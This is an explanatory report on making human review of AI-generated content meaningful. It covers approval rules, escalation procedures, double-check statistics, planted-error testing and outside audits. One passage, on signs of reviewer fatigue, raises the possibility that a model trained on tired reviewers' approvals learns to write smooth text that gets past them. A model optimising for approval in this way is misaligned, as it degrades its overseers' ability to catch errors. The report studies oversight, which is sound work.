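How long an approval lasts depends on what the reviewer approved. If she read and approved a fixed text, a later change of model doesn't make that text less accurate. The model version is still worth recording, because if that version turns out to have a fault, the company can find everything else it wrote. But if she approved a system whose later answers will go out unread, her approval rests on tests of one combination of model, prompt and sources, and should end when any of them changes.

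| Event | Approval of a fixed text | Approval of a system that answers unread |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody edits the text, even slightly | Lapses | Not applicable |
| The provider or the company replaces the model | Stands | Lapses until somebody repeats the tests |
| Somebody changes the prompt, the settings or a filter | Stands | Lapses until somebody repeats the tests |
| The reference information changes | Lapses for every text that relies on it | Lapses until the system uses the new information and passes the tests |
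| The company wants to use it for a new audience or channel | Lapses | Lapses |
| The expiry date passes | Lapses | Lapses |

Software should enforce these rules by blocking release, because Theramex and Otsuka Europe showed how easily people keep using approved material after the facts behind it have changed.

Publishers that rely on human review to avoid the AI Act's labelling rule can keep much less detailed records. Under the European Commission's voluntary code of practice, *CoP Transparency of AI generated content* (2026), most signatories using this exemption must identify who holds editorial responsibility, which can be the company itself, and describe the staff and measures they devote to review. Media companies may rely on their existing editorial standards instead. The code expressly does not require signatories to document individual reviews. This spares small publishers a lot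 of paperwork, but a company that keeps no other records can't show later whether anybody read a particular text.

### One approver or a committee

A committee can combine a doctor's knowledge with a lawyer's, which a single approver rarely can. But each member may assume that another has done the reading, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Programmers at Meta had a version of this problem when they sent a code change to a whole team for review instead of to one person. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes an experiment in which software randomly picked one of its top three suggested reviewers and added that person by name to some of these requests. This largely stopped team members from leaving the review to each other. One developer worried that the named reviewers would neglect other work, but changes that already had a named reviewer did not spend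 significantly longer in review.

Evidence from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, seems to contradict this. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66,318 code changes and found that those sent to a group rather than an individual were less likely to break something that had worked before. The odds ratio was 0.70 after adjusting for the size of the change and many other factors. About 26% of all the changes caused such a fault, and this odds ratio would reduce a 26% risk to about 20%. Group requests took about as long as individual ones.

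The groups did not achieve this by having more people read each change, since both kinds of request averaged 1.16 completed reviews. Kucera and colleagues suggest that members who chose a change from the group's queue may have been better suited to it than the reviewer its author would have picked. However, the requests were not assigned at random, so teams that use group requests may simply cause fewer faults. Some teams delete the group request as soon as a member takes the change, so nobody else spends time on it.

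The two findings are compatible if a qualified group decides who takes an item and that person then becomes responsible for it. The group needs a deadline, after which software assigns the item to someone. When an item needs several kinds of expertise, each specialist can sign for a stated question, such as whether the doses are right. One of them should also sign for the whole item, because the overall impression can mislead even when every specialist's part is accurate.

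### Whether a second check catches more

If two reviewers each miss 20% of defects, it is tempting to conclude that together they miss only 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%. This is correct only if their misses are independent, meaning that the second reviewer is no more likely to miss a defect that the first one missed. The general rule is

share both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

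Suppose that 10 of every 100 defects are too subtle for either reviewer to see, and that each reviewer also misses 10 of the other 90 at random. Each reviewer then misses 20%. Together they miss the 10 subtle defects and about one other (90 × 1/9 × 1/9 ≈ 1.1), or about 11%, which is almost three times the 4% given by multiplying 20% by 20%. If they miss exactly the same defects, 20% get through and the second check catches nothing that the first missed.

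*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested second checks by asking people to find rare letters hidden in images that resembled mammograms. People who worked alone found 40% of the targets. Pairs whose members couldn't see each other's marks found 71%, more than the 65% expected from two independent people who each performed at the solo rate. But members of pairs individually found more than people working alone, about 50% and 46%, and two independent people with those rates would find 73%. The pairs' higher total is therefore not evidence that their misses overlapped less than chance would predict. Pairs also raised nearly twice as many false alarms, 3.0 per 320 images compared with 1.6, though both figures are very low.

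In another experiment, the second inspectors could see marks that they believed came from a partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors. For the last quarter of the images, Cymek removed the marks, as if a reliable partner had stopped paying attention. The second inspectors then found 34% of the targets, about the same as people working alone, and the pairs still found 67%. Seeing a partner's work therefore seems to have done little harm. It did more harm in an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, which is closer to text review. People checking a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable colleague did not.

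Hospitals have used second checks for decades, with discouraging results. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers watched nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. The rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of these doses. Only 36 (1.0%) received an independent check, and in 92.5% the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Among doses that required a double check, double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, plausible range 0.65 to 1.21). Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, which adds up to 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

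Errors were less likely when nurses double-checked a dose without having to (odds ratio 0.71). Something about the dose may have worried them, or the nurses who chose to check may have been more careful in general. Either way, these checks had a purpose beyond the signature. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards where two nurses had to sign for each medicine, quotes a nurse explaining the opposite attitude: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, participants completed a median of one of the seven steps in a double check.

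Because hospitals rarely carry out second checks independently, these studies don't prove that such checks fail. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors. It also notes that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. A second reviewer should therefore not know who the first was or what they decided. Where possible, one reviewer should start from the text and the other from a list of the facts and warnings it ought to contain, so that they are less likely to miss the same things.

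A second check adds less than the first, even when it is independent. If each reviewer misses 20% of an item's defects, the first reading stops 80% of them and the second stops another 16%. If both readings take equally long, rereading an item prevents more harm than reading a new one only if the reread item's expected harm before any review was more than five times as great (0.80 ÷ 0.16). An organisation that already releases some answers unread should therefore reserve second checks for its most dangerous material.

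### The moral crumple zone

One objection to naming an approver is that the name may mainly give the organisation someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents involving automated systems, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the loss of an Air France airliner in 2009. She argues that people may hold a human operator responsible for an outcome over which the operator had limited control. Her term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary of her work from EPIC, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

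Amazon's response to a series of outages in March 2026 shows how this could happen in AI deployment. An internal briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to changes that engineers had made with generative AI. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers then had to get a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed the connection to AI, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. It said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer's action caused it, not faulty AI-written code.

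Amazon may be right about the cause, and experienced engineers may well catch mistakes that their juniors miss. But after the next outage, a senior engineer's name will be on the change, whether or not that person had time to understand it. The rule could be a real safeguard if Amazon relieved these engineers of other work, but if it added the reviews to a full week, they are in the position Elish describes.

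The best reply to Elish is that an organisation may hold a reviewer accountable only if it also gives her the time, information and power to stop a release. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "fictional human oversight" to mean much the same as nominal review. It recommends testing whether reviewers really have that time, information and power, along with expertise and the organisation's protection.

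The reply is sound, but a company can claim to meet these conditions as easily as it can claim to review its output. One way to attach some risk to the claim is to have the manager who sets the workload sign for it. If he gives a reviewer 400 answers for a five-hour day, she has 45 seconds for each. When an answer that needed four minutes turns out to be wrong, the record should show that he set the workload.

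Even under good conditions, an organisation shouldn't punish a reviewer for each error she misses. A reviewer who catches 80% of defects will still miss one in five, and if she expects a reprimand for each, she will start refusing sound items or hiding her mistakes. It is fairer to hold her responsible for doing the steps she attested to, and the organisation for the errors that remain when she does.

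### What it costs to refuse

Boeing offers a well-documented example of pressure on people whose job includes withholding approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees inspect and approve work on its behalf. In August 2020, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $1.25 million over the treatment of these employees at a South Carolina plant (FAA, 2020). It alleged that managers had harassed them to make them inspect faster and had threatened to replace them (Insurance Journal, *Boeing Facing $1.25M Fine by FAA for Undue Pressure*, 2020). A manager who reported undue pressure was then refused an interview for a promotion.

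Of the $1.25 million penalty the FAA proposed, $1,066,655 was for the reporting structure. According to Anchorage Daily News' *FAA proposes fining Boeing $1.25 million for exerting pressure on safety reps* (2020), the inspectors answered to managers who should have had no say in their inspections. Five years later, the FAA found that a Boeing employee had pressed one of these delegated reviewers to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the reviewer had already determined that the aircraft did not meet the standards. Colleagues put pressure on these reviewers even though their authority came from a federal regulator. Someone who reviews chatbot answers on a short contract has far less protection.

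GlobalLogic's raters work on such terms. Some told the Guardian that they faced "tighter and tighter deadlines", as quoted in Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*. In September 2025, GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people after several complained about pay and conditions, according to an AFP story that Casilli reposted in *New Report by AFP*. The complaints may not have been the reason, but it would be natural for the remaining raters to think they were.

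A throughput target can discourage refusals even when no one threatens the reviewers. Suppose a reviewer has five hours a day and a target of 75 items, which allows four minutes each. Approving takes one click, while refusing means writing an explanation and answering the marketing team, which takes another 20 minutes. Five refusals add 100 minutes of work, so she finishes 50 items and misses her target by a third, while a colleague who approves everything meets it.

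Organisations can remove most of this penalty by counting a refused item as finished and setting aside time for disputes. The review form should require some evidence for approvals as well as refusals, so that approving isn't the quicker option. Paying a bonus for refusals would encourage false alarms. Someone with no release target should write the reviewer's appraisal, and a manager should need that person's agreement to remove her from the work.

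### An escalation procedure

*Beyond accuracy* advises organisations to record who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. The procedure below does this for a refused item. It resembles the way drug companies settle committee disputes, but adds firm deadlines and a route that bypasses management. The deadlines suit ordinary customer communications and can be shorter for urgent work.

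1. **Triggers.** Anyone involved may escalate when the owner of an item rejects a reviewer's objection, when two reviewers disagree, or when a reviewer lacks the time, knowledge or source to decide. Pressure to approve is also a trigger, and so is the discovery of an error in something already released.
2. **Hold.** The software blocks the item as soon as a reviewer refuses it. She writes down which words she objects to, what a reader might wrongly conclude, and what the source supports.
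3. **Reply.** Within four working hours, the owner changes the text, supplies better evidence or asks for a decision.
4. **Decision.** A named person with knowledge of the disputed question decides within one working day. A senior specialist decides questions of fact and a lawyer decides questions of law. Neither may have a release target, and each has a named deputy.
5. **Default.** If the deadline passes without a decision, the item stays unreleased.
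6. **Overruling.** A decider who overrules the reviewer writes down why and signs the release in his own name. Nobody may ask the reviewer to sign, and her refusal stays in the file.
7. **Outside route.** The reviewer may take the matter to someone outside the management line, such as the chair of the board's audit committee, who can extend the hold. That person also receives a list of all overrulings every month.

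Holding an item back can cause harm. If a company has to warn customers about a dangerous product, someone could be injured during a day's delay. The company should have a plain warning written and approved in advance for such cases, so it can send that while people argue about the longer text.

The monthly list also helps show whether the procedure works. If the reviewers never escalate anything, they may agree with every item or have given up objecting. If one executive overrules nearly every refusal, either the reviewers are applying the wrong standard or they have no real authority to refuse.

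### A disputed email

Suppose a travel insurer's model drafts an email to 40,000 customers with the line "We pay 9 out of 10 claims within five days." The company plans to send it at 09:00 on Wednesday. At 10:00 on Tuesday, a reviewer opens the source, a dashboard that reads "Paid in 5 days: 90%".

She finds that the percentage covers only approved claims and that the five days start at approval. Of the last 1,000 claims, the company approved 700 and paid 630 of those within five days of approving them. That is 90% of approved claims but 63% of all claims. Approval typically took 12 days. She refuses the email and explains that a customer would expect the money five days after making a claim.

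Marketing replies at 13:30 that the figure is correct and offers to add a footnote. The reviewer answers that most people will read only the headline. At 14:00, marketing asks for a decision from the head of claims, whose pay doesn't depend on sales. He has until 14:00 on Wednesday to decide, so the email misses its 09:00 slot and remains unsent.

At 11:00 on Wednesday, he agrees with the reviewer and proposes "Once we approve a claim, we usually pay it within five days." She checks the new sentence against the figures, rereads the whole email and signs that version. It goes out on Thursday, a day late. The company also searches for the old sentence elsewhere, finds it in a standard chat answer and takes that answer down. Somebody then corrects the dashboard label so that the model doesn't repeat the mistake.

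If the reviewer had misread the dashboard, the head of claims could have told her on Tuesday afternoon, and the email would still have gone out on schedule. If he had sided with marketing, he would have had to explain in writing why customers would understand that the five days start at approval. She could still have taken her objection to the chair of the audit committee. If customers had later complained about the email, an investigator would have found his reasons and signature on the release, along with her refusal.

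## Testing whether the review works

A file with a signed refusal and a signed overruling shows who decided what, but not what share of errors the reviewers stop. To measure that share, an organisation has to compare the reviewers' decisions with known answers, or with the decisions of a slower and more careful reader. Both tests depend on good records, and occasionally the records alone are enough to show that the review is a sham.

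### What to record for each item

The record for model output can combine the contents of a drug company's job bag with the version details that a signature has to cover. It should also include any information the reviewer got from the software.

| Record | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| The exact text, with the versions of the model, prompt and reference documents | Which text the approval covers, and whether anyone changed it later | That the reviewer read it |
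| The sources and software findings on her screen, and which sources she opened | Whether she had the passage she needed | That she read the passage or understood it |
| How long she had the item open, and how long she was active in it | The most time she can have spent on it in the system | That she spent the time reading |
| Her judgement before and after she saw the software's findings | Whether she changed her mind after seeing them | Which judgement was right |
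| Her edits, word for word | What she corrected | What she missed |
| Her reason for approving or refusing | That she noticed a particular problem or passage, if the reason is specific | Much at all, if she gives the same reason every time |
| The approver's name, role and login | Whose account approved the item, and whether that person had the authority on paper | That this person made the decision, or felt free to refuse |
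| Refusals and overrulings, with the name of whoever overruled | How the organisation treats objections | How many objections reviewers kept to themselves |
| Errors that came to light after release | Some of the reviewers' misses | How many errors nobody has found |

Most of these records are better evidence that a review was careless than that it was careful. If the correct dose appeared only in a document the reviewer never opened, she approved the dose from memory or on trust, but even if she opened it, she may have looked at the wrong paragraph. Software should collect the entries while she works, because people who fill in a form later tend to write down what should have happened.

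### Time and override rates as warning signs

At 250 words a minute, a 600-word leaflet takes almost two and a half minutes to read, before any checking, so an approval after 40 seconds is a warning sign. A longer time doesn't prove careful reading, just as the timestamps in a job bag don't. A shorter time isn't always bad either, since the English mammogram readers sped up without missing more cancers.

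Changes over time are more useful than any single figure. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI systems wears down the attention and skill that the overseer needs. They suggest watching for these signs:

- Review time falls while the approval rate stays the same.
- Reviewers spend no longer on complicated work than on simple work.
- Reviewers disagree with the system less often as they tire or as the work gets harder.
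- Reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.
- The system's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire.

The last sign reflects a worry about training. Developers often train models on people's approvals, and a tired reviewer will approve whatever reads smoothly. A model trained on those approvals could learn to write in a way that tired people accept. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop but don't measure it. Their position paper reports no test of whether any of the five signs predicts missed errors.

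In this example, reviewers start with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Their override rate then falls, either because the model improves or because the reviewers get worse. Testing the review matters because the override rate alone doesn't distinguish between these causes.

| | At the start | Better model | Worse reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective items | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 80% | 40% |
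| False alarm rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Override rate | 2.58% | 1.79% | 1.78% |
| Defects released per 10,000 items | 40 | 20 | 120 |

The override rate falls by the same amount in both cases, but the organisation releases six times as many defects in one as in the other. The fall is therefore a good reason to test the reviewers, but it doesn't justify praising or blaming them.

If time per item or the share of items changed became a target, it would no longer show how carefully people review. Reviewers can meet a four-minute minimum by leaving each item open while they answer email, or a 3% change quota by making trivial edits.

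### Planted errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to put known errors into the queue. Someone outside the review team takes sound items, puts one defect into each, and mixes them with the day's work. Software must block the release of these items even if a reviewer approves them, and somebody should test that block before planting any dangerous errors.

Suppose the reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors. Their measured catch rate is 75%, but another 60 errors would probably have given a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard formula for the range of true rates that fit a sample. With n planted errors, a measured rate p, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

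[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 63% to 84%. An organisation that needs a catch rate of 80% couldn't tell from this test whether it had reached it. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many planted errors.

A team that catches all 60 errors could still have a miss rate of nearly 5%. If reviewers miss a share m of such errors, the chance that they catch all 60 is (1 − m)⁶⁰, which is 5% when m is 4.9%. For a team that misses none of n errors, this upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 ÷ n.

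The overall figure can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose the planted errors were 30 wrong numbers and 30 missing warnings, and the reviewers caught 28 of the wrong numbers (93%) but only 17 of the missing warnings (57%). The total would still be 45. Sixty planted errors are also too few to rank six reviewers. If each reviewer sees ten and one of them catches seven, the interval for her catch rate runs from 40% to 89%.

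A reviewer who refused everything would catch every planted error, so the queue also needs some items that specialists have confirmed to be sound. The share of those items she refuses is her false alarm rate.

Reviewing the planted errors takes little time, though writing convincing ones takes longer. Sixty planted errors a month is three per working day, and at four minutes each they use 12 of the 1,800 minutes that the six reviewers in the capacity calculation have each day.

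### What airports do, and the objections

Airports have tested screeners with planted threats for many years. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener flags it, and then displays a message that it was a test. Supervisors can then measure how well screeners detect threats they might otherwise never see in their careers. The airport study of session lengths also used simulated threats, because real ones are far too rare to provide enough data.

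A good score on these images doesn't guarantee that the whole checkpoint works. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester had a fake bomb taped to his back, which no X-ray of a bag would reveal. An organisation that reviews model output should likewise send a few errors all the way from the draft to the last step before publication, as well as planting them in the reviewers' queue.

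Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and propose that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. Retraining seems the least promising option when the reviewer already knew the rule, as many of Otsuka Europe's staff did. They also suggest canaries for the AI system itself, such as asking it to summarise a deliberately deleted file to see whether it reports that it can't.

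One objection is that planted errors are unrealistic. A weapon added to an image by software may look pasted on, and an error invented by a person may be cruder than the ones a model makes. The best errors to plant are therefore real ones the organisation has found through complaints and earlier tests, moved into new items.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the test. If planted items lack a customer number or always arrive at ten in the morning, somebody will notice and tell the others. An organisation can detect this by comparing the catch rate for planted errors with the rate for real ones. If reviewers catch 90% of the planted errors and 60% of the real ones, they have probably learned to spot the tests, or the tests are too easy.

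Loss of trust is harder to repair. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that a company may later use the data to judge the reviewers. It would help to tell reviewers that the queue contains tests, explain who sees the results, and keep individual scores from whoever sets their pay. Reviewers who expect tests may look harder, which is welcome, but the measured catch rate may then hold only as long as the company keeps planting tests.

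### Rereading approved items

Planted errors cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of. To find other kinds, a second reviewer can reread a random sample of approved items, with more time and the official sources. The second reviewer shouldn't know who reviewed an item first or what that person decided, so the sample should have some refused items mixed in.

If she finds no defects in 300 approved items, the rule 3 ÷ n gives an upper limit of about 1% on the defect rate. A team that approves 9,000 items a month could still be releasing about 90 defective ones. This assumes that she finds every defect. If she finds only 80% of them, the limit rises to about 1.25%, or roughly 112 items a month.

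The result is the share of *approved* items that are defective, which is different from the catch rate. To estimate the catch rate, the organisation also needs the number of real defects that the reviewers stopped:

catch rate = defects stopped ÷ (defects stopped + defects released)

Suppose the reviewers stopped 150 defective items that month, and the second reader finds three more in her sample of 300 approved items. That is 1% of the sample, which suggests about 90 defective items among all 9,000 approved, so the estimated catch rate is 150 ÷ 240, or 63%. But the confidence interval for three in 300 runs from about 0.3% to 2.9%, so the catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 83%. At ten minutes an item, this imprecise estimate takes 50 hours to produce, but it is still worth having because the second reader may find a kind of error that nobody had thought to plant.

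According to *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes*, complaints to the Swedish drug industry's own regulators had exposed 23 violations among 124 advertisements for antidepressants. Researchers who evaluated the advertisements independently found 24 more. The regulators might not have agreed with all 24, but a count based on complaints alone would have missed about half of the errors.

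Finding an error also does little good if nobody acts on it. *Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden* reports that companies often stopped using an advertisement within two or three weeks of a ruling. In three of the 23 cases, the company kept using the advertisement, once for 88 weeks, and was not reprimanded again.

### Comparing two reviewers

When two people review the same items independently, comparing the errors they found can give a rough estimate of how many they both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. They catch, mark and release some animals, then see how many in the next catch have marks.

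Suppose reviewer A finds 40 defects and reviewer B finds 30, with 20 in common. B found 20 of A's 40, or half. If B finds half of all defects, and she found 30, there must be about 60:

total = (A's finds × B's finds) ÷ finds in common = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Between them they found 50 different defects (40 + 30 − 20), so they missed about ten. With numbers this small, chance alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 50 to 70.

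Defects that both reviewers are unable to find are a bigger problem. If the batch contained another 20 defects that A and B couldn't find because both relied on the same outdated document, they would still find 40 and 30, with 20 in common, and the formula would still give 60. But the true total would be 80, and they would have missed 30 defects instead of 10. The estimate is best treated as a minimum when the reviewers have similar training and sources.

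The estimate can also be too high. If A looks mainly for medical errors and B for legal ones, they will have few finds in common even if they miss very little. If they had ten in common instead of 20, the estimate would be 120. The method works best when both reviewers have the same instructions. A third person should first confirm that everything they found is a defect.

### Outside review under a corporate integrity agreement

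An organisation that runs these tests on itself can plant easy errors or choose a lenient second reader. After a fraud case, US health authorities make some companies pay for outside review under a corporate integrity agreement. The company accepts several years of compliance duties, and the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS-OIG) agrees in return not to seek to exclude it from Medicare, Medicaid and other federal health programmes.

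Veloxis Pharmaceuticals entered into a corporate integrity agreement in August 2026. The government alleged that the company had paid kickbacks to hospital staff and specialty pharmacies to increase sales of Envarsus XR, a drug for kidney transplant patients. Veloxis admitted liability and agreed to pay more than $46 million. HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2026) with the company lasts five years and requires it to hire an *independent review organisation*, which carries out two kinds of review.

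In the *systems review*, the outside firm examines the company's written rules and processes in 21 areas, including how medical, legal and regulatory staff review promotional material and escalate their concerns, and whether the company's pay schemes encourage improper promotion. The firm does this review in the first and fourth years, and repeats it for any process that changes materially in between.

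In the *transactions review*, which takes place every year, the firm checks samples of what the company actually did:

- For each call plan, the list of doctors and institutions that sales staff are to visit, it compares 50 names with the company's own criteria.
- In the first year, it examines 70 paid arrangements with health professionals, including at least 45 speaker events and five advisory boards. It checks, among other things, that there was a contract, a documented need and a fee at market rates, and that the company used the work it paid for.
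- From the second year, it also re-examines five of the company's own audits.
- HHS-OIG can add up to three subjects a year.

These samples can reveal widespread failure but not occasional lapses. If all 50 names sampled from a call plan are in order, up to about 6% of the whole list could still be wrong. If five sampled advisory boards have no faults, as many as 45% of all the boards could still have them.

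The agreement doesn't require the outside firm to reread a sample of approved advertisements, although HHS-OIG could add that as an extra subject of review. The closest requirement is that the company's own monitors sit in on at least 35 speaker events a year, or 10% of them if that is more, and spend full days with sales staff. Leaving out the sample makes sense in a case about kickbacks, but a similar arrangement for model output would need one. Otherwise, the outside firm might confirm that a committee follows its procedure without learning whether the committee catches errors.

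The board of directors must also meet at least quarterly to oversee compliance and hire an independent expert to assess the programme in the first and fourth years. After each year, every director signs a resolution stating that the board has made "a reasonable inquiry" and believes the programme is effective. A board that can't sign must explain why in writing. Executives certify their own departments and can lose up to three years of performance pay over serious misconduct. These requirements give senior people a reason to ask questions, but their signatures can be doubted for the same reasons as a reviewer's.

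The outside firm must also disclose whether it used generative AI for its review or report and certify that it verified the results, though the agreement doesn't specify how.

The company chooses the outside review firm. According to HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement FAQs*, the inspector general doesn't recommend firms, but can reject the company's choice and can later ask for a replacement. The same guidance covers agreements with hospitals and doctors, whose outside reviewers usually examine a random sample of 100 paid claims. If the provider can't produce the documents for a claim, the reviewer must count it as an error and may not replace it with another claim. Otherwise, a provider could improve its results by withholding the documents for its worst claims.

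Roane and Wilson (2021), in *Compliance Corner*, list a lack of recorded evidence among the most common findings in reviews of companies' contracts with people who can send them business. Such a finding shows poor control but does not establish whether the contracts were improper.

### Whether these agreements work

Nobody seems to have measured whether corporate integrity agreements make drug promotion more accurate. In *Office of Inspector General's Use of Agreements* (2018), Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 652 agreements with health organisations of all kinds from July 2005 to July 2017. HHS-OIG imposed 41 financial penalties for breaches, with a median of $18,000, and excluded four organisations from federal programmes. These figures could mean that most organisations complied or that HHS-OIG enforced the terms leniently. GAO set out to describe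 the oversight rather than measure its effect.

In a supplement, GAO found that 15 organisations had more than one agreement in that period, including Pfizer, Merck and Sanofi-Aventis. If every other agreement was with a different organisation, that is 15 out of 633, or 2.4%. The low figure offers little reassurance, because it includes only misconduct that the government discovered and settled with a new agreement. Pfizer had already signed three agreements before it signed another in 2009 as part of a $2.3 billion settlement over the promotion of four drugs, according to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*. That history suggests that an agreement does not reliably reform a company, although closer monitoring may also uncover more misconduct.

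Bunks (2021), in *Are U.S. Government Enforcement Actions Effective at Improving Business Ethics?*, found that health companies' social responsibility scores rose in the three years after 37 enforcement settlements. But the improvements he singles out were in diversity and community, which have little to do with whether an advertisement is true. In a second study, of 88 foreign bribery cases across all industries, scores began to rise when the misconduct came to light, on average four years before the settlement. The terms of a settlement can't explain an improvement that began before it. A better test would have outsiders reread random samples of a company's promotional pieces before, during and after an agreement.

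### Asking people to explain what they approved

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes a different kind of outside test, for AI companies whose staff accept AI-generated code and experiments. An independent auditor chooses a piece of work, studies it, and calls in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, they explain how it works, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to work out their answers. For each important question, at least one of them must give an adequate answer.

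If the team fails, the company must pause every release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the gap. The same pause applies if the team doesn't hold the meeting in time. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. The company may appeal, but the pause continues during the appeal. The proposal also forbids punishing individuals for a failure, since people who fear for their jobs have more reason to cram or cheat.

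The number of audits depends on how common failure is. If a share q of all work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one bad case, but if q is 5%, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. A modest programme would therefore detect a general loss of understanding but could easily miss a few bad cases.

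Nobody has piloted the audits yet. The proposed pilot would run at least 22 audits over three months and take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time. That is about 45 hours per audit, which is far too much for a leaflet. A manager could run a small version by choosing an item that a reviewer approved that day and asking her what its main claims rest on. The item should be from the same day because someone who reviews 75 items can forget ones she did read. A good answer is evidence that she read the item. But she might understand it well and still have missed a wrong dose, so the conversation can't replace planted errors.

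The paper's data measure how actively people review code. In public AI projects, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell between early 2024 and June 2026, to 36% of the earlier rate for changes with a trace of AI and 46% for the rest. This doesn't prove that reviewers became less careful, because the typical regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code. If reviewers had written as many comments as before, the rate would have fallen to about 35%. According to the paper, such figures don't prove good or poor understanding, whether they hold steady or drop, and auditors should use them only to decide where to look.

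### A checklist for judging a review process

Whoever asks these questions should request the records behind each answer and choose the samples themselves. Questions 8 to 10 matter most, because an organisation that can't answer them doesn't know whether its review is meaningful.

1. What share of released items did a person review? Compare the release log with the review log, and both with what the organisation tells its customers.
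2. How many minutes does each item get? Divide the reviewers' hours by the number of items, then try to check five items at that speed.
3. Can reviewers open the official source from the review screen, and who keeps it up to date?
4. Do reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's?
5. Does anyone who appraises the reviewers or sets their workload gain from a release?
6. What happened to the last ten refusals, and who overruled any of them?
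7. Does the software block an item that is unapproved, edited after approval or expired? Have somebody try to release one of each on a test system.
8. What is the catch rate for each serious type of error? Ask for the number of planted errors, the date and the interval.
9. What is the false alarm rate, and how did the organisation measure it?
10. How many approved items did an independent person reread last quarter, and what did that person find?
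11. Which errors did customers or regulators report? Trace one back to what the reviewer saw on her screen.
12. What did the organisation change after its last bad result, and did it repeat the test?
13. Are the records complete? Pick 20 released items at random and count every missing record as a failure.
14. Can a reviewer explain, without software, what the main claims in an item she approved today rest on?
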